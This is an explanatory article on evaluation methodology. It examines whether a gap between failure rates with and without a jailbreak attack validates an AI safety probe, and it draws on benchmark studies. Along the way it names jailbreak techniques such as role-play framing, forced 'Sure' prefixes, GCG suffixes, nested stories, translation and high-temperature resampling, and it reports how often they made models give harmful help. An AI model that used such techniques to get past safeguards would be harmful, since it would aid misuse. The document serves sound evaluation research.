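# Discrimination delta as a validity check for safety probes

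## What a safety probe and its discrimination delta are

A safety probe is a test item or scenario that an evaluator runs on an AI system and scores as pass or fail for one safety property, such as refusing harmful requests or ignoring instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page. Evaluators usually run a set of probes, and they often run it both as written and with an attack added, which is a change to the input meant to make the system fail. The discrimination delta is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it.

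A large delta does not prove that a probe works, though evaluators often offer it as proof. A probe that gives the same score to a system under attack as to the same system left alone looks useless. But a probe that gives very different scores may still be measuring the wrong thing, just as an alarm that rings over a burning pan may be detecting heat rather than smoke.

The phrase "discrimination delta" does not appear to have a published source, but the quantity is known by another name.

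### The judge, the two conditions and the formula

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Its notation fits a safety probe well. The system L receives a prompt P and returns a response R = L(P). A judge J takes the prompt and response and returns 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The judge can be a person, a second language model, or a rule as crude as a search for a particular string of words. An attack is a transformation τ that turns P into a new prompt τ(P), for instance by adding a suffix that tells the system to begin its answer with "Sure". The unaltered prompt is the special case in which τ changes nothing.

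That special case is the clean condition, and the same items with a real attack make up the attacked condition. For a probe with n items, each run once per condition, the failure rates (FR) and the delta (Δ) are:

FR(clean) = (1/n) · Σ J(L(Pᵢ); Pᵢ)

FR(attacked) = (1/n) · Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Δ = FR(attacked) − FR(clean), in percentage points

The judge scores the response against the original prompt Pᵢ in both lines. If the judge scored the attacked response against the disguised prompt instead, the two rates would measure different things and their difference would mean very little.

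Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the judge J from the "oracle", the criterion that the evaluator cares about. When a company's policy sets the standard, the oracle would be an expert ruling on whether a response broke that policy. Evaluators seldom have such rulings for every response, so they use J as a stand-in, often a poor one. The criterion can be bad too. The paper's deliberately silly example defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but useless as a definition of safety.

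### A worked example

Take an invented probe with 50 requests that a chat model ought to refuse. The evaluator sends each request once in plain words and once inside a role-play frame, in which the model is to speak as a character who answers everything. The results, item by item, are these:

| | Fails under attack | Passes under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails clean** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Passes clean** | 21 | 27 | 48 |
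| **Total** | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The clean failure rate is 2/50, or 4%. The attacked failure rate is 22/50, or 44%. The delta is therefore 40 percentage points.

In the table's inner cells, 21 items fail only under attack and one fails only in the clean condition, so the delta is (21 − 1)/50 = 40%. The item that fails in both conditions adds one failure to each rate and cancels out, and the 27 items that pass in both add no failures. A different table could have the same totals of 2 and 22, and so the same delta, if 20 items failed only under attack, none failed only in the clean condition and 2 failed in both. A reader who has only the delta, or even both failure rates, therefore cannot work out how many items changed their result.

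The attack success rate, a much more common figure, is the 44% on its own. It counts an item that fails in both conditions as a success for the attack, even though the model failed that item without any attack. Subtracting the clean rate corrects this, but it doesn't correct for a bad judge. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, declined to count a large attack success rate as stronger evidence where the judge or the number of permitted attempts was unclear. The same caution applies to the delta because the attack success rate is its first term, so an unclear judge makes the delta just as unclear.

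### Other uses of the word "probe", and another name for the delta

The term "safety probe" has no settled meaning. SPLX's *Safety*, a vendor's documentation page, applies it to high-risk prompts with pass or fail results, the sense given above. Microsoft uses "probe" more narrowly in RAMPART, a tool for testing AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answering), which it released with *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). RAMPART runs are either attacks or probes. Microsoft's *Attacks* describes an attack as an attempt to manipulate the agent, with a verdict of "unsafe" if the judge detects the attacker's objective. A probe has "no injection phase", according to Microsoft's *Probes*. The tester sends ordinary prompts, and the verdict is "safe" if the judge detects the expected behaviour. In the documentation's example, the tester asks for the sum of 2 and 2, and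 the reply should contain a 4.

A RAMPART probe is thus close to the clean condition by itself. Subtracting its failure rate from that of a RAMPART attack gives a delta only if the tester set both runs to score the same property on the same items. Otherwise the two rates may count different failures, such as obeying a planted instruction in the attack and failing to add 2 and 2 in the probe.

Unlike a safety probe, which is a test that someone runs on the system from outside, an activation probe is a component of a safeguard. It is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes layer by layer as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, study activation probes as a defence against misuse and find that they perform poorly when inputs shift from short to long.

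The delta's other name comes from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark introduced the "Resilience Gap" (a jailbreak is a prompt that someone has written to get round a system's safeguards). Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, keep the same measure and define it through the non-violating response rate, NVR, which is the share of responses that break none of the benchmark's safety rules:

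RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

A response that does not violate the rules is a pass, so NVR = 1 − FR in each condition. Substituting gives

RG = (1 − FR(clean)) − (1 − FR(attacked)) = FR(attacked) − FR(clean) = Δ

In the worked example the pass rates are 96% and 56%, again a gap of 40 points. The design is also the same. Maple and colleagues send each of 264 "seed" prompts to a system directly, then transform it with a jailbreak and send it again under the same settings, so that the wording changes but the harmful objective doesn't.

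The two formulas agree only if every response counts as either a pass or a failure, but RAMPART's judges can also return "undetermined". Suppose that in the example, 5 of the 28 passes under attack became undetermined and the evaluator kept them in the total. The delta would still be 40 points if calculated from failures, but 96 − 46 = 50 points if calculated from passes. An evaluator who allows a third verdict therefore has to decide how to count it before interpreting either figure.

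### A measurement of the system or a check on the probe

MLCommons uses its gap to describe how easily a jailbreak gets past a system's safeguards, which can differ a great deal between systems with similar scores on plain prompts. On this interpretation, a gap of 40 points means that the attack made the model fail on an additional two-fifths of the items. This assumes that the probe is valid, meaning that its items really call for the behaviour in question and its judge scores both conditions properly. Maple and colleagues check their judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are evidence separate from the gap.

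Someone who has just built a probe will tend to use the 40 points in the other direction, as evidence about the probe. They reason that the attack made the model less safe, that a good probe should detect this, and that their probe did. This reading assumes instead that the attack changed the safety property the probe is meant to measure.

The two interpretations are easy to confuse because they use the same arithmetic. For example, a cook might put a thermometer in a pan of water, light the stove, and see the reading rise by 40 degrees. The rise checks the thermometer if the cook knows in some other way that the water is 40 degrees hotter, and it measures the change in the water if the cook already trusts the thermometer. Without either, the cook can conclude only that the reading rose.

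Suppose the chat model in the example did supply harmful content in the 22 attacked items that the judge marked as failures. Then the model is fragile, and the probe has detected this. Now suppose instead that the model answered the 21 role-play prompts that failed only under attack with harmless stories, and that the judge marked every one as a failure because it found no refusal. The delta is still 40 points, but the attack has not made the model less safe, and the probe is a bad one. The delta can't distinguish the two cases, though an expert could do so in an afternoon by reading the 21 responses. An evaluator who infers that the probe is good because the attack worked, and that the attack worked because the probe registered it, is reasoning in a circle.

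Many attacks have a track record, which gives a defender of the second reading some independent grounds for thinking they weaken a system's refusals. But the track record is mostly a list of attack success rates, each scored by a different judge. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published rates for the attacks they adopted, and they attribute part of the problem to the lack of a standard definition of success. Some studies count any response that does not explicitly refuse, while others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. An attack with a high success rate by the first standard may have little effect on the property a new probe is meant to measure.

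### Construct validity and known groups

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score reflects the property that its users take it to measure. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment. Some tests can be checked against an outside criterion. For example, an employer who wants to predict job performance can compare test scores with later performance. Other tests sample from a body of content that everyone accepts as the thing to be tested. Construct validity matters when neither is available, as with anxiety or intelligence. Safety properties are much more like anxiety than job performance, because a list of 50 requests can't cover everything that "refusing harmful requests" includes, and any judge's verdicts can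 be disputed.

Later writers treated validity as a property of how a score is used. The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity* (2018) takes this view from the profession's testing standards, which use the phrase "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". A probe can therefore be called valid only for a particular use of its score, and the delta has at least two uses.

The established practice closest to the delta is the known-groups method. A researcher finds a group of people who have a trait and a group who lack it, and checks that the test gives them different scores. Strokengine's *Known groups method* gives the example of a depression scale, on which people known not to be depressed should score lower than people known to be depressed. Cronbach and Meehl describe an older case, in which Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing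 church members with people who did not attend. Finding no difference would have seriously challenged the scale, but finding one established less, because the scale was meant to measure attitude and attendance is only a rough sign of it.

Cronbach and Meehl say that too close a match is also a bad sign. Some churchgoers are lukewarm and some absentees are devout, so a scale that sorted the two groups perfectly would probably be measuring attendance. Similarly, they say that an intelligence-test item that correlates 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would "surely be suspect". By the same reasoning, a probe on which every attacked item failed and every clean item passed should be checked further, because it might be detecting the attack's wording.

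A delta compares one system with itself, which also has a precedent. Cronbach and Meehl write that when people are hard to tell apart except by the test, an experimenter can induce a difference within the same person and see whether the test detects it. Their example is a study of whether people remember unfinished tasks better when their ego is involved. The investigator gives instructions meant to involve the ego in one task and contrary instructions for another, then compares what the subjects recall. The weakness of this method is that the instructions may not have had the intended effect. Coaching raises a similar difficulty. If scores rise with coaching, that supports the test as a measure of intellect when the coaching improves a pupil's thinking in school, but counts against it when the coaching improves only test-taking.

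An attack resembles coaching in this respect. The evaluator knows that the attacked prompts contain the attack, just as Thurstone and Chave knew who went to church. But the known-groups argument depends on a change in the model's disposition to refuse, and the presence of the attack does not establish that change. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that rejecting the null hypothesis "does not finish the job" of construct validation. The job is to state how far the test reflects the construct, which a difference between two groups does not show.

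The discrimination in "discrimination delta" is easily confused with discriminant validity. The delta measures how well a probe tells two conditions apart, whereas discriminant validity requires that a measure not capture things it isn't intended to measure. A depression scale that mostly picks up anxiety lacks discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) traces the requirement to Campbell and Fiske in 1959. The statistician Martin Bland, discussing a questionnaire that separated people with heart failure from people without it, notes that this ability is "often called 'discriminant validity'", but telling groups apart doesn't establish discriminant validity in the stricter sense. The probe in the worked example separates plain prompts from role-play prompts by 40 points, and it would do so equally well if its judge were reacting to fiction.

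## What a large delta rules out

Some probes cannot produce a large delta, and the formula alone is enough to identify them. A probe whose items never fail scores 0% in both conditions, so its delta is zero. A probe that always fails, perhaps because its judge looks for a refusal phrase that the model never uses, scores 100% in both conditions and also has a delta of zero. The delta stays close to zero, too, if the verdicts have nothing to do with the attack. This would happen if the judge tossed a coin, or if a bug in the test software dropped the attack before it reached the model. An evaluator who gets 40 points can cross all of these off. (Coin-tossing could produce such a gap by luck, but with 50 items it would do so about once in 25,000 tries.)

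Excluding these faults is useful because they do occur, but the delta excludes them only for the set of items as a whole. A delta of 40 points over 50 items means that at least 20 items passed clean and failed under attack, so up to 30 may be useless. In the worked example, 27 items passed in both conditions. The delta would be the same whether the model is good at refusing those requests or the requests are so mild that no answer could count as harmful.

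### From the gap to its cause

Suppose the evaluator also kept everything else fixed, including the 50 requests, the model, the settings and the judge. The attack is then the only systematic difference between the two runs, so apart from chance it must have caused the extra failures. This claim is narrow because "the attack" means everything the evaluator added to the prompt, including its length and odd format, and "failures" means responses the judge scored as failures.

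The full inference from a large delta to a good probe has five steps:

1. The judge scored more failures with the attack than without it. This is the delta itself.
2. Adding the attack caused the extra scored failures. This follows if the items and settings matched.
3. The extra scored failures were real, meaning that the model did something the safety property forbids. Someone has to check the responses to establish this.
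4. The model failed because the attack weakened that property, and not because, say, the attack left it confused about the request. This requires a comparison with other changes to the prompt.
5. The probe measures the intended property.

A large delta from a matched design shows that the attack caused the extra scored failures, but not why they happened.

Even if every extra failure is real, the model may have failed for different reasons. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates two of them with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how ready the observer is to report one. The study treats an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the report. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate FA is the share of safe requests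 that it refuses. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones, while a higher c means the model is less inclined to refuse any request, safe or unsafe.

In the worked example, H falls from 96% to 56% under attack. Suppose the evaluator also sends harmless requests, and the model refuses 20% of them in the clean condition (an invented figure). If the attack reduces these needless refusals to about 0.7%, d′ stays at 2.6 while c rises from about −0.5 to 1.1, which means the model still distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones as well as before but is much less willing to refuse. If needless refusals stay at 20%, d′ falls to 1.0, which means the model has become much worse at distinguishing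 them. The delta is 40 points in both cases. A probe containing only requests that a model should refuse has no false alarm rate, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which change occurred.

### How far a large delta should move an evaluator's belief

A large delta is still some evidence that a probe is valid, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. All the probabilities in this example are invented. An evaluator believes that a new probe either is valid or merely tracks the attack's wording, for instance because its judge marks any response written in character as a failure. She gives each possibility 50%. A valid probe would produce a large delta with probability 0.9, since some attacks don't work, and a probe that tracks wording would do so with probability 0.7. After seeing a large delta, she should believe that the probe is valid with probability:

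(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The large delta has raised her estimate that the probe is valid by only six percentage points. Even if a valid probe were certain to produce a large delta, her estimate would rise only to 59%, because an invalid probe has a 0.7 chance of producing one too.

She would do better to look for a result that a wording-tracker seldom gives. One such result is a large delta together with a flat sham condition, a run with a harmless change that matches the attack in length, format and position and that causes few or no extra failures. Say a valid probe gives this combined result with probability 0.8 and a wording-tracker with probability 0.1:

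(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 89%

The combined result is slightly less likely than a large delta alone if the probe is valid, but far less likely if the probe is bad.

Running the same attack again adds very little evidence, because a probe that tracks the attack's wording will most likely produce the same large delta each time. An evaluator who treated ten such runs as independent evidence would calculate a probability of over 92%, which is too high.

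The delta is much more useful against the faults described at the start of this section. Suppose the evaluator assigns a 20% probability to the probe being broken and 40% to each of the other two possibilities, and a broken probe would show a large delta with probability 0.01. Observing a large delta lowers the probability that the probe is broken to 0.3%. It raises the probability that the probe is valid from 40% to 56%, but it also raises the probability that the probe tracks wording from 40% to 44%.

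For some probes, 0.7 is surely too pessimistic. If people have already checked the judge's verdicts on attacked responses, 0.2 might be fairer, and a large delta would then raise the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 82%. But the delta would justify that increase only because someone had done the checking. Researchers who develop questionnaires treat group differences in a similar way. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social research, lists differentiation by known groups as one of four indicators of construct validity, alongside convergent validity (whether different measures of the same thing agree), discriminant validity and correlation analysis.

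### A published gap between unlike prompts

*Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025) uses a gap of this kind to validate its benchmark of camouflaged jailbreaks, which are prompts that present a dangerous design task as ordinary engineering. One asks for a security drone that can identify and neutralise threats with minimal human intervention. The benchmark has 400 camouflaged harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. GPT-4o scored three small open models' responses from 0 to 20 on several scales, with higher scores for safer or better responses. Average scores were about 18 to 20 for the benign prompts and about 9 to 12 for the camouflaged ones. Because of this contrast, Zheng and colleagues call the benign results "a crucial validation of the evaluation framework itself".

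This gap is a difference in average scores rather than failure rates, so it isn't strictly a delta, but the inference is the same. It rules out a judge that gives every response 20, or every response 10. It can't be attributed to the camouflage, because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

The most obvious difference between the camouflaged and benign prompts is that only the camouflaged ones ask for dangerous things. The clean version of a camouflaged request for a weapon is the same request in plain words. A benign prompt removes both the camouflage and the request for a weapon, so the comparison cannot show how much either contributed.

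The camouflaged prompts are also often highly technical, while the benign ones are simpler. One benign prompt, for example, asks for a short story about a friendly robot who helps a gardener. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this difference in complexity and say that it may explain the gap in content quality (about 13.5 against more than 19).

They make this concession about content quality, but their other scores suggest that it should extend further. "Technical feasibility" measures whether a response respects physical and engineering limits, which is not a safety property. For the Llama model, it averages 11.8 on camouflaged prompts and 19.8 on benign ones, a gap of 8 points, compared with 6.6 points for "safety awareness". If the benchmark were mainly detecting a loss of safety under camouflage, safety awareness should drop at least as much as technical feasibility. The larger drop in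 technical feasibility is easier to explain if the camouflaged prompts set harder tasks.

The paper's separate measure of compliance casts more doubt on the comparison. The models fully obeyed every benign prompt and 377 of the 400 harmful ones (94.25%), refusing the other 23. Since they carried out nearly every request in both sets, the scores may differ largely because the requests did, and a judge that looked only at the prompts could have produced much of the gap. The compliance results were also identical for all three models. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to shared vulnerabilities, but a judge that reacted mainly to the prompts could also produce it.

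The paper's appendices contain two examples that are better evidence for the judge. When a model refused to design an improvised stun device, the judge gave the refusal 20 out of 20 on four scales, including safety awareness and harmful potential. When a model supplied instructions for something described as a bomb, the judge gave it between 0 and 5 on every scale. Both requests were harmful, so the difference in scores evidently came from the responses. Comparing all the refused and answered prompts among the 400 would be a much better test of the framework than comparing weapon designs with stories about gardening robots.

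### What controls at both ends miss

Matching the prompts would solve that benchmark's main problem, but even a perfect match would not fix a bad scoring rule. The clearest evidence comes from tests of task ability, which don't measure safety but can also have bad scoring rules. Their builders can run two controls, a reference solution that should pass and a run that does nothing and should fail.

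The do-nothing run can catch basic faults in a benchmark. τ-bench-Airline, a test of AI agents in airline customer service, includes some deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the benchmark, more than a GPT-4o agent did. They argue that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the capability in question. The two control runs check this condition for only two agents, a solver that should succeed and a non-solver that should fail.

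*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for how much this leaves out. It describes a system that automatically builds test tasks to find where AI agents fail. Each task has an instruction, a working environment, a pass/fail checker and a reference solution. The system accepts a task only if the reference solution passes and the do-nothing run fails, so every accepted task has the largest possible gap between its two controls. A language model then reads the instruction and the checker to see whether they agree.

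Over 1,451 rounds of building, the control runs rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected 638 more that had passed both controls, at least 58% of the candidates that reached it.

The most common defect, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. For example, a task might ask an agent to add up a column of sales figures and save the total in a report, while the checker only looks for a report file. The reference solution would pass because it creates the file, and the do-nothing run would fail because it doesn't. An agent that saved an empty file would also pass, but neither control run tries that. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation for the shortcuts in their tasks.

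In 323 rounds the checker did not evaluate the requested outcome, and in 255 it enforced a requirement missing from the instruction (a round could have several defects). A reference solution can easily satisfy an unstated requirement because the system that builds the task supplies both the solution and the checker. In one case, the system turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task. With a matching checker and reference solution, such a task could pass both controls without testing the original question.

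The same language model built the tasks and reviewed them, so the 638 rejections are not confirmed defects. The model probably rejected some good candidates, and it also missed some bad ones. Huang and colleagues manually audited 20 of the resulting environments and found a wrong expected answer in one and an ambiguity about the required format in five others.

A safety probe can have the same fault. The judge that mistook harmless role-play stories for failures would still score a plain refusal and a full set of harmful instructions correctly, so controls at those two extremes would not expose the fault. The delta is also a weaker control than ProbeAgent's pair of runs, because Huang and colleagues know what their do-nothing run did, while an evaluator with only a delta does not know what the attacked responses contain.

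A test can be flawed even if one system behaves well on it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, and found 24 tasks with exposed shortcuts. Several agents completed such tasks properly, but other agents could still use the shortcuts. Likewise, an evaluator might read every attacked response from one chat model and find that all the scored failures were real, yet the judge could still wrongly score harmless fiction as a failure when testing a model that writes it more often.

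### A control at the clean end

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILECYBENCH*, show what a control on the clean side alone can establish. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can find vulnerabilities in 13 Android applications. An agent submits an exploit, the software replays it, and executable checks then look for broken security properties. For example, one check triggers if an outside app has changed the phone location that a home-automation system uses to unlock the front door. (The paper calls these checks "probes", but they score the attacker's success and not the safety of an AI system.)

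For the baseline, Zhang and colleagues replaced the exploit with a stub that took no action. No check triggered when the stub stood in for a malicious app on the phone (13 applications) or for a remote attacker (the 12 that also allow one). This is equivalent to a clean failure rate of zero, so a trigger after a real exploit is unlikely to be background noise. However, each result comes from a single run, so a rare false alarm could have been missed.

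Zhang and colleagues say that the baseline "bounds spontaneous triggering only". It doesn't test whether an exploit could set off a check without doing the damage, for instance by writing the marker text the check looks for. They try to prevent this with a separate safeguard, which is to base the checks on trusted records instead of the exploit's own claims of success. Because the baseline uses a stub that does nothing, it also doesn't test whether a harmless app running on the same phone could set off the checks. A safety probe with a clean failure rate of zero has a similar gap, because its judge may never have been given a harmless response to an unusual prompt.

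Zhang and colleagues tested the attacked side with 24 exploits whose effects they already knew, and 19 (79%) triggered at least one application-specific check. This is better evidence than a delta alone, because they had established what the exploits did without relying on the checks. But they had found the exploits themselves, so the 79% measures how well the checks cover known effects, not how many unknown vulnerabilities they would catch.

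The agents' results still provide little support for most of the individual checks. Only 34 of the 414 application-specific checks triggered in those runs, and none of the 81 generic ones did. A check may not have triggered because no exploit violated its property, or because the check is broken.

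## How sampling and scoring distort the delta

In the worked example, the evaluator sent each of 50 requests once per condition and got a delta of 40 points. Another 50 requests of the same kind would give a different number. The same 50 might too if they were sent again, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. Before explaining the delta, an evaluator should work out how much of it could be due to chance.

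### The interval around 40 points

Each item's two results form a pair, and only the pairs in which the verdict changed affect the delta. If b of the n items fail only under attack and c fail only in the clean condition, the standard error (SE) of the delta is:

SE(Δ) = (1/n) · √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]

The standard error (SE) is roughly how far an estimate from a sample of this size tends to fall from the value an unlimited sample would give. In the example b = 21, c = 1 and n = 50, so SE = √(22 − 8)/50, or about 7.5 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 25 to 55 points. The evaluator has good evidence of a gap, but much weaker evidence that it is nearer 40 points than 30.

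If an evaluator publishes only the two failure rates, readers have to calculate the delta's standard error as if the conditions were unrelated samples. This hardly affects the standard error in the example, because so few items failed in the clean condition, but it can affect it a lot. Suppose 20 of the 50 items failed in the clean condition and 25 failed under attack, with six failing only under attack and one only in the clean condition. The delta is 10 points, and its standard error is 5.1 points when calculated from the pairs but 9.9 points when calculated from the two rates alone.

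McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the true delta could be zero. If the attack had no effect, an item whose verdict changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the 22 changed items would behave like 22 coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 1 is 2 × (1 + 22)/2²², or about one in 91,000. The 28 unchanged items don't affect the result, so the test is a poor guide to the size of the delta. Six changes in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.03 whether the probe has 50 items (a delta of 12 points) or 5,000 (a delta of 0.12 points).

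Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, applied these methods to models that send each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". They tested whether running fewer experts, which operators can do to save time, weakens refusals. They put 472 harmful requests into the same jailbreak and sent them to each model twice, once with all its usual experts and once with about two thirds of them. On one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the share of responses the judge rated harmful rose from 46.6% to 65.0% with fewer experts. This 18.4-point gap compares two versions of a model under one attack, so it isn't a delta, but the pairing and arithmetic are the same.

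The researchers took two precautions that would suit any delta. First, because about one in 20 tests of a change with no effect looks significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, they applied Holm's correction to their 21 planned tests. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, and so on. Second, they reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order to see how large a gap appears without any modification. The gap never exceeded 2.75 points in 84 such comparisons. An evaluator can easily get a similar baseline by running the clean condition twice. These models did not sample their words at random, and the baseline would probably be higher for a model that does.

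### Probes kept because of their gaps

The interval above assumes that the evaluator chose the probe before seeing its results. Someone building a test suite may instead write many candidate probes, run them all, and keep the ones with a large delta. Suppose a developer writes 500 probes and runs each one 10 times per condition, and every probe has a true failure rate of 20% with or without the attack. By the binomial distribution, about 12 of the 500 (2.4%) will still show a delta of 40 points or more, mostly because, by chance, they failed once or not at all in the clean condition. The average delta of these 12 will be about 43 points, but it will be close to zero if the developer runs them again.

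A real pool of candidates would also contain some good probes. If 25 of the 500 really go from 20% to 60% under attack, about 15 of them will pass the 40-point filter, along with about 11 of the 475 that the attack doesn't affect. Roughly two in five of the selected probes would then have passed by chance, and the average delta of the selected probes would fall to about 23 points on fresh runs.

The remedy is to throw away the runs used for selection and report only new ones. More runs per candidate also help. With 50 per condition, a 40-point gap on a scenario with no true effect would be five standard errors from zero, and a developer would be unlucky to see even one in 500. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues went further and used new items. Three of their nine models had shown a significant rise in harmful compliance, by 6.6 to 18.4 points. They fixed their analysis in advance and tested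 these three on 889 requests that they had held back, where the rise was 5.8 to 21.4 points. Luck in the original selection therefore can't explain it. (A developer who selects probes on one kind of attack may also end up with a set suited to that attack, and fresh runs of the same attack won't reveal this.)

Selecting on the clean result alone causes a similar problem. An evaluator might drop every item that the model fails without an attack, on the grounds that such items can't show an effect. If each item fails 20% of the time in both conditions, the remaining items have a clean rate of 0% by construction and an attacked rate of 20%, so the delta is 20 points even though the attack has no effect. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) used requests that had each drawn an explicit refusal in plain form with random sampling off, then ran the attacked versions with it on. That is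 reasonable for the paper's purpose of comparing judges on identical responses, but anyone calculating a delta from such items should rerun the clean condition with the attacked condition's settings.

### One try against fifty

Many attacks make repeated attempts and count a request as a success if any attempt works. If a single response fails with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is:

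1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance of at least one success in K = 50 independent tries is 64%. An evaluator who gives the clean condition one try and the attacked condition 50 will therefore report, on average, a delta of 62 points for an attack that has no effect.

The size of the distortion depends on how failures are spread across items. If one item in 50 always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is also 2%, but the share of items that fail at least once in 50 attempts is still only 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, which varied how randomly the model chose its words. Users control this randomness mainly through a number called the temperature. The average failure rate for a single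 response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one failure in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to fail, but moved others from almost never failing to failing occasionally. A request that fails 3% of the time has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 49 attempts.

They ran this experiment because a published comparison had given one attack far more attempts than the other. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that varying these settings broke Llama 2 13B's safeguards on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses per request, and the 31% from a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of failure per response gives a 98% chance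 of at least one failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, with no jailbreak applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a failure. In the earlier evaluation, the best jailbreak had scored 88% with a similar number of attempts, and the clean baseline had scored 31% with one attempt per request. The best jailbreak's apparent delta is thus 57 points against one clean attempt per request, but only 5 points against 50.

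The 5-point figure is very rough because the two studies used different judges. The temperature was also far above normal settings, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, are not really harmful. Llama 2 is also an old model, released by Meta in 2023. If a newer model fails a plain request once in 10,000 tries, 50 tries raise its failure rate only to 0.5%. The 83% therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models, though the formula applies to any of them.

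Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, removed one of these doubts by using an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 100 times each, and scored the answers in three ways. A keyword judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a failure. A classifier, which is a small model that earlier researchers trained on human preferences, also scores the answers. A rubric judge is a language model that checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The last column of the table shows results for an attack that translates each request into four less common languages and keeps the highest-scoring answer.

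| Judge | Plain request, one try | Plain request, 100 tries | Translation attack, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Rubric | 0% | 50% | 2% |

One of the researchers also read the model's repeated answers and found that it actually gave harmful help on about 42% of the requests, all of which it had refused on the first try. Nguyen and colleagues describe this figure as an informal estimate.

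They recommend running the clean condition with the same settings and number of responses as the attack, and reporting a single-try baseline as well. The number of tries can change a result even when the attack, model and judge stay the same. DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories, succeeded on 32% of requests on another model, Vicuna, with one try and on 66% with five. Against the one-try clean rate of 24%, its delta would be 8 points or 42. (If every request had failed independently 32% of the time, five tries would have given 85%, so the requests probably differed a good deal in difficulty.)

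Even with the same number of responses, the two conditions can differ, because some attacks rewrite the prompt after each refusal and the clean condition does not. If a delta remains with a matched baseline, it can reasonably be attributed to the attack's changes to the prompt, including changes based on earlier refusals. With an unmatched baseline, part of the delta comes from the attack having more attempts.

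### How judge errors enter the delta

Extra attempts raise the chance of a judge error as well as a real failure. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 50. Judge errors can change the delta even with one attempt per condition.

Let α be the true failure rate, meaning the share of responses that violate the standard the evaluator cares about. The judge flags some of these true failures, and the share it flags is its true positive rate (TPR). It also flags some of the true passes, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). A response is a true failure with probability α and a true pass with probability 1 − α, so the expected rate that the evaluator observes is:

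E(observed rate) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, subtracting the clean version of this equation from the attacked version gives:

E(observed Δ) = (TPR − FPR) · (α attacked − α clean)

The factor TPR − FPR is at most 1. A judge with the same error rates in both conditions therefore shrinks the delta on average and can't create one where the true delta is zero. For example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true delta of 40 points appears as 32.

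This reassuring result fails when the attack also changes the judge's error rates. In the table, all figures are invented:

| Judge's error rates | True rates, clean and attacked | Observed rates, clean and attacked | Observed delta |
|---|---|---|---|
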